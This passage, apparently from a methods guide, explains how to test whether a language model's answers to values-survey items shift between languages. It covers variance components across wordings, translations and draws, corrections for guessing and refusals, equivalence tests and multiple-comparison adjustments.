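Calculating that standard error requires separating the kinds of variation, because they don't all shrink at the same rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes a way to do this with a crossed design, in which every item appears with every wording under every condition. Each answer is then a sum of separate effects, and statistical software estimates how much each varies. Messing's conditions are models and temperatures, and all the demonstrations are in English. With language as the condition, the model becomes

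answer = overall mean + language + item + wording + (language × item) + (language × wording) + (item × wording) + (language × item × wording) + draw

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. If a formal instruction lowers the answers in Swahili but not in English, that is a language × wording interaction.

| Term | What it represents | What happens to it in a comparison of two languages |
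|---|---|---|
| Language | A shift shared by all items | It is what the researcher wants to measure |
| Item, wording, item × wording | Effects that are the same in both languages | They cancel if both languages use the same items and wordings |
| Language × item | A shift that is larger on some items | It shrinks only with more items |
| Language × wording | A wording that moves answers in one language only | It shrinks only with more wordings |
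| Language × item × wording | A wording that moves one item in one language | It shrinks with more items or wordings |
| Draw | Sampling noise | It shrinks with more draws, wordings or items |

For *N* items, *V* wordings and *R* draws of each combination, the variance of the average gap is

2 × [σ²(language × item) / *N* + σ²(language × wording) / *V* + σ²(language × item × wording) / (*N* × *V*) + σ²(draw) / (*N* × *V* × *R*)]

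The factor of 2 appears because both languages contribute error. If one language is noisier, its half of the total is computed from its own variances. Only the last term contains *R*, so asking the same prompt a thousand times does not change the other three. If the claim concerns only the items in the survey and not values in general, the language × item term is part of the answer and no longer counts as error.

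The analysis needs its own term for translation, which shrinks only with more independent translations. If each item has only one translation per language, this term cannot be separated from the language × item term.

Changes to the instructions or the order of the options can be fully crossed with the items because they apply to any item. A paraphrase of the divorce item can't be used for the item on taxes, so each paraphrase belongs to one item, and paraphrase effects average out over all paraphrases of all items.

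The main reason to cross the controls instead of running them one at a time is to detect interactions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B English profiles of European Social Survey respondents and tested how well it ranked countries. Naming the respondent's country improved the ranking on most items but worsened it on reversed items, whose numbers ran against the direction of the question. When the prompt also described the two ends of the scale in words, the country name helped on eight of the ten reversed items too. The model apparently had information about the countries but misread the scale. Testing the country name with only one format would have missed this. Similarly, a model might misread a bare number scale in Amharic but not in English.

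Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) provide some evidence of how large the interactions with language can be in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. They asked 18 open models to name mythological figures, using five paraphrases in English and five in the language of the tradition, such as Finnish or Ukrainian. Failures under two paraphrases correlated at 0.57 within a language and 0.29 between languages. So if a model fails a question in one Finnish wording, it is likely to fail it in another, but failure in English is much less predictable. However, these were questions of fact, in languages with far more text than Hausa.

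If a second model scores free-text replies, the language term also includes that model's scoring tendencies, because it may score similar content differently in another language. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) makes this point about replies on commercial brands.

### What more data can and cannot fix

Messing shows that confidence intervals can be too narrow when researchers leave out the terms that don't shrink with more data. In one test, language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The usual 95% intervals, based on one judge and one prompt, captured the average result over all judges and prompts reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result of one arbitrary setup.

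Which source of variance is largest depends on the task. On a set of safety questions, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, wording accounted for 2.7% after Messing excluded a prompt that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. With that prompt included and its cut-off replies marked wrong, wording accounted for 70%. One badly translated survey instruction could make a model look just as sensitive to wording.

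Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that crosses all the factors, then calculating which extra data would reduce the error most. For a values survey, the pilot might use five items, five wordings, two translations and five draws in each language. That makes 500 answers in all if English also has two independently written versions. Variances estimated from two translations are very rough, but they're enough to show whether translation matters more than sampling noise.

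### Finishing the example

Suppose the researcher tests the divorce item with ten wordings and 20 draws of each, or 200 answers per language. The variance of each average is the wording variance divided by 10 plus the draw variance divided by 200:

English: 0.5² / 10 + 0.6² / 200 = 0.025 + 0.002 = 0.027

Second language: 1.2² / 10 + 2.24² / 200 = 0.144 + 0.025 = 0.169

The standard error of the gap is √(0.027 + 0.169), or about 0.44. The one-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, which narrowly passes the usual test for significance. A 95% interval that allows for having only ten wordings runs from just above 0 to just under 2.

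Most of the remaining error comes from the wordings, so how the researcher divides up the draws matters a great deal:

| Wordings | Draws of each | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.31 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.33 | 3.0 |

Twenty wordings with ten draws each take the same number of model calls as ten wordings with twenty draws each, and they do better than ten wordings with unlimited draws. Writing and checking the extra wordings adds expense, however, and for a language like Shona this work is likely to be the study's largest expense.

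The calculation also assumes that the wordings are independent. If all ten come from one translator who always uses the same word for "justifiable", the effect of that word doesn't average out. Suppose the choice of translator typically moves the average by 0.8 points. With one translator, the standard error rises to 0.91 and the gap is only 1.1 standard errors. With four translators, the gap is 1.7 standard errors, which is still not significant.

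Now suppose translation is not a problem and the shift is as reliable as it seemed. Comprehension checks put the guessing share at 40%. Guesses average 5.5, so the average of the answers that depended on the question is

(7.0 − 0.4 × 5.5) / (1 − 0.4) = 4.8 / 0.6 = 8.0

This equals the English average, and the gap is gone. The shift was statistically reliable and still not a difference in values.

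With real data, the correction would be less precise, because dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the error in the second average, and the guessing share has its own error. If that share is estimated from 500 check questions, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 0.7, so the model could still be more than a point stricter or more permissive in the second language. If it is estimated from only 20 questions, the share could be anywhere from 13% to 67%, which would put the corrected average between 7.2 and just over 10, and the upper end of that range is off the scale. The researcher could say that guessing is enough to explain the shift, but not that the model's view is the same in both languages.

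### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may also refuse a question, say it has no opinion, or write something that the software can't convert to a number. The way the researcher scores these replies can create a shift between languages. Suppose a model always answers 8 in English, but in a second language it refuses 30% of the time and otherwise answers 8. If the researcher scores each refusal as the midpoint, 5.5, the average in the second language becomes 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 7.25, and the model looks less permissive there only because of the scoring rule.

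Replacing refusals with the midpoint also makes a model look steadier than it is, because every refusal becomes the same number. AceGPT-7B refused the item on national pride under all 30 introductions, so Nguyen and Ahmad left it off their map of cultures. When they filled in the midpoint as an illustration, the model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They warn against drawing conclusions from this position.

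In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) also used the midpoint for unreadable answers when comparing 66 models with Swiss politicians. The models' distance from the average politician remained significant when other values replaced the midpoint. All those questions were in German, so the rule could not create a difference between languages. Barmettler's second test covered 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, and counted unclear replies as refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German versions, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison of votes rather than fill in answers for it.

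Leaving refusals out is better than filling them in, but it can hide real differences, just as dropping failed items can, since models often refuse the items on which countries differ most, such as homosexuality, abortion and national pride. Unreadable answers can also cluster on certain formats. In one of Wang's English tests, Llama 3.1-8B gave no readable answer to about a quarter of the prompts, mostly those with long scales. When Wang kept only the items with good coverage, the median correlation with the countries' real averages fell from 0.17 to zero, because the models otherwise did best on the long scales.

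A simple safeguard is to calculate how much the missing answers could change the average. If the refusals, which are 30% of responses, were all counted as 1, the second-language average would be 5.9. If they were all counted as 10, it would be 8.6. The English average of 8 lies inside this range, so we can't tell from the data whether the model would be stricter in the second language if it always answered. Its higher refusal rate in that language is still a finding.

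Refusals can be more common in the language with more text. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. The models failed to give a usable answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and every model failed more often in English. Kimi-K2's rates were 34.1% in English and 6.5% in Chinese. The researchers kept these cases separate from the scores and never counted them as zero.

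Their figures depend on a retry rule, though. They repeated a failed question up to four times and kept the first usable answer. If a model refuses half the time, independently on each attempt, all five attempts fail only about 3% of the time. A model that refused half the time in one language and 10% of the time in another would therefore appear to have almost the same refusal rate in both. Researchers should report how often the first attempt fails.

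For low-resource languages, the evidence comes from tests of knowledge instead of values. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of open medical questions in nine languages, but about 14 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600. In *Kaleidoscope* (2025), which uses exam questions with images, unanswered questions were concentrated in languages with less text. The small model Pangea-7B left 130 unanswered in Hindi and 452 in Telugu. Refusal rates as low as GPT-4o's would hardly affect an average, but questions about values may lead to many more refusals than medical ones.

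To compare the rates, the researcher should match the questions across languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) does this for refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, using an exact McNemar test. The test uses only the prompts that the model refused in one language but not the other. Suppose a model refused 12 prompts only in Somali and three only in English. If language made no difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Even if a model refuses all 100 prompts, its true refusal rate may be below 100%, and *SomaliBench Eval* reports an interval from 96% to 100% for that result.

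### Small differences and many items

A claim of no meaningful difference between languages requires an equivalence test, because a non-significant gap is not enough to support it. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, the analyst first decides, before looking at the data, what the smallest difference that would matter is. The usual version of the test then checks whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between minus and plus that amount.

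Suppose the smallest difference that matters on a ten-point scale is half a point. An average gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15 has a 90% interval from about −0.15 to 0.35. The whole interval is within half a point of zero, so the researcher can treat the answers as equivalent. In the divorce example, the corrected gap is exactly zero, but its 90% interval extends more than a point in each direction, so the researcher can't conclude that the answers are equivalent. A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter, such as a gap of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, which is clearly above zero and clearly below half a point.

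The limit should be based on the subject matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by at least 30 points, and also reported results for limits of 3 and 7. For a language shift, the researcher could use the typical difference between two careful English wordings, measured in a separate pilot. Choosing the narrowest limit that passes after seeing the data is a weaker procedure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such limits but uses them only to state which larger effects the data exclude, and calls the result inconclusive when the limit is too wide to be useful.

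Surveys with many items need a further correction, because some items will show a significant shift by chance. The strictest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of items. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Barmettler used, is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 / *m*, and accepts the shifts with that p-value and all smaller ones. On average, no more than about 5% of the shifts it accepts should be false.

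Suppose a survey has ten items, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the rest above 0.05. Without correction, five items show a significant shift. With Benjamini–Hochberg, four remain significant, since 0.019 is below its limit of 0.020 but 0.030 is above its limit of 0.025. With Bonferroni, two remain significant. The divorce gap, with a p-value of about 0.04, would probably not be significant under either method as one item among many.

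Permutation tests need enough shuffles to reach the corrected significance threshold. With 100 items, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, but a test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below about 0.001. Reaching 0.0005 takes at least 1,999 shuffles.

An effect can also be statistically significant yet no larger than the variation between two runs of the same study. Wang ran an identical setup twice, measured how much the results differed, and interpreted only effects larger than that difference. This check is easy to add to a comparison between languages.

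### An order of work

The order of the steps matters, because some results make the later steps pointless.

1. State the claim and the smallest gap that would matter. A claim about one item needs many wordings of that item, while a claim about values in general also needs many items.
2. Run the comprehension checks in English and then in the second language. If the English checks fail, repair the prompt or the scoring. If accuracy in the second language is close to chance, stop.
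3. Run a small crossed pilot and use its variances to decide how many wordings, translations and draws to collect.
4. Collect the main data with the same items and option orders in both languages and with independent translations. Keep every reply, including refusals and failed first attempts.
5. Compare the rates of refusals and unreadable answers before looking at the averages.
6. Calculate the gap with a standard error that includes wording and translation, and correct for the number of items.
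7. Correct for guessing and other answering habits, and carry the uncertainty of the correction into the interval.
8. Compare what remains with the same-language control and, if the claim is about the speakers' values, with the speakers' own answers.

With 20 items, two languages, ten wordings of each item and 20 draws per wording, the design requires 8,000 calls to the model. Levy Yeyati and colleagues have come closest to it, but only in English, Spanish and French.

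| Result | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| The model fails the checks in English too | The setup is faulty, and nothing follows about language |
| Accuracy on the checks is close to chance in the second language | Cannot tell, because the answers contain almost no information about values |
| Refusal rates differ, and the missing answers could reverse the gap | The model is less willing to answer in one language; cannot tell whether its values differ |
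| The gap is not significant, and its interval extends beyond the smallest gap that matters | Cannot tell; more wordings or translations are needed |
| The 90% interval lies within the smallest gap that matters, before and after the correction for guessing | Any difference on these items is too small to matter |
| The gap is reliable but disappears with independent translations | The original translation probably caused the shift |
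| The gap is reliable, but the correction for guessing leaves an interval that includes both zero and large gaps | Guessing could explain the shift; cannot tell whether a value difference remains |
| The gap survives the corrections but is no larger than the gaps between wordings in one language | The shift may be only wording sensitivity |
| The gap survives every check but does not match the speakers' answers | The model has a stable tendency that depends on the language, but there is no evidence that it has adopted the speakers' values |
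| The gap survives every check and matches the speakers in direction, structure and specificity | The shift is good evidence that the model expresses values closer to the speakers' in their language |
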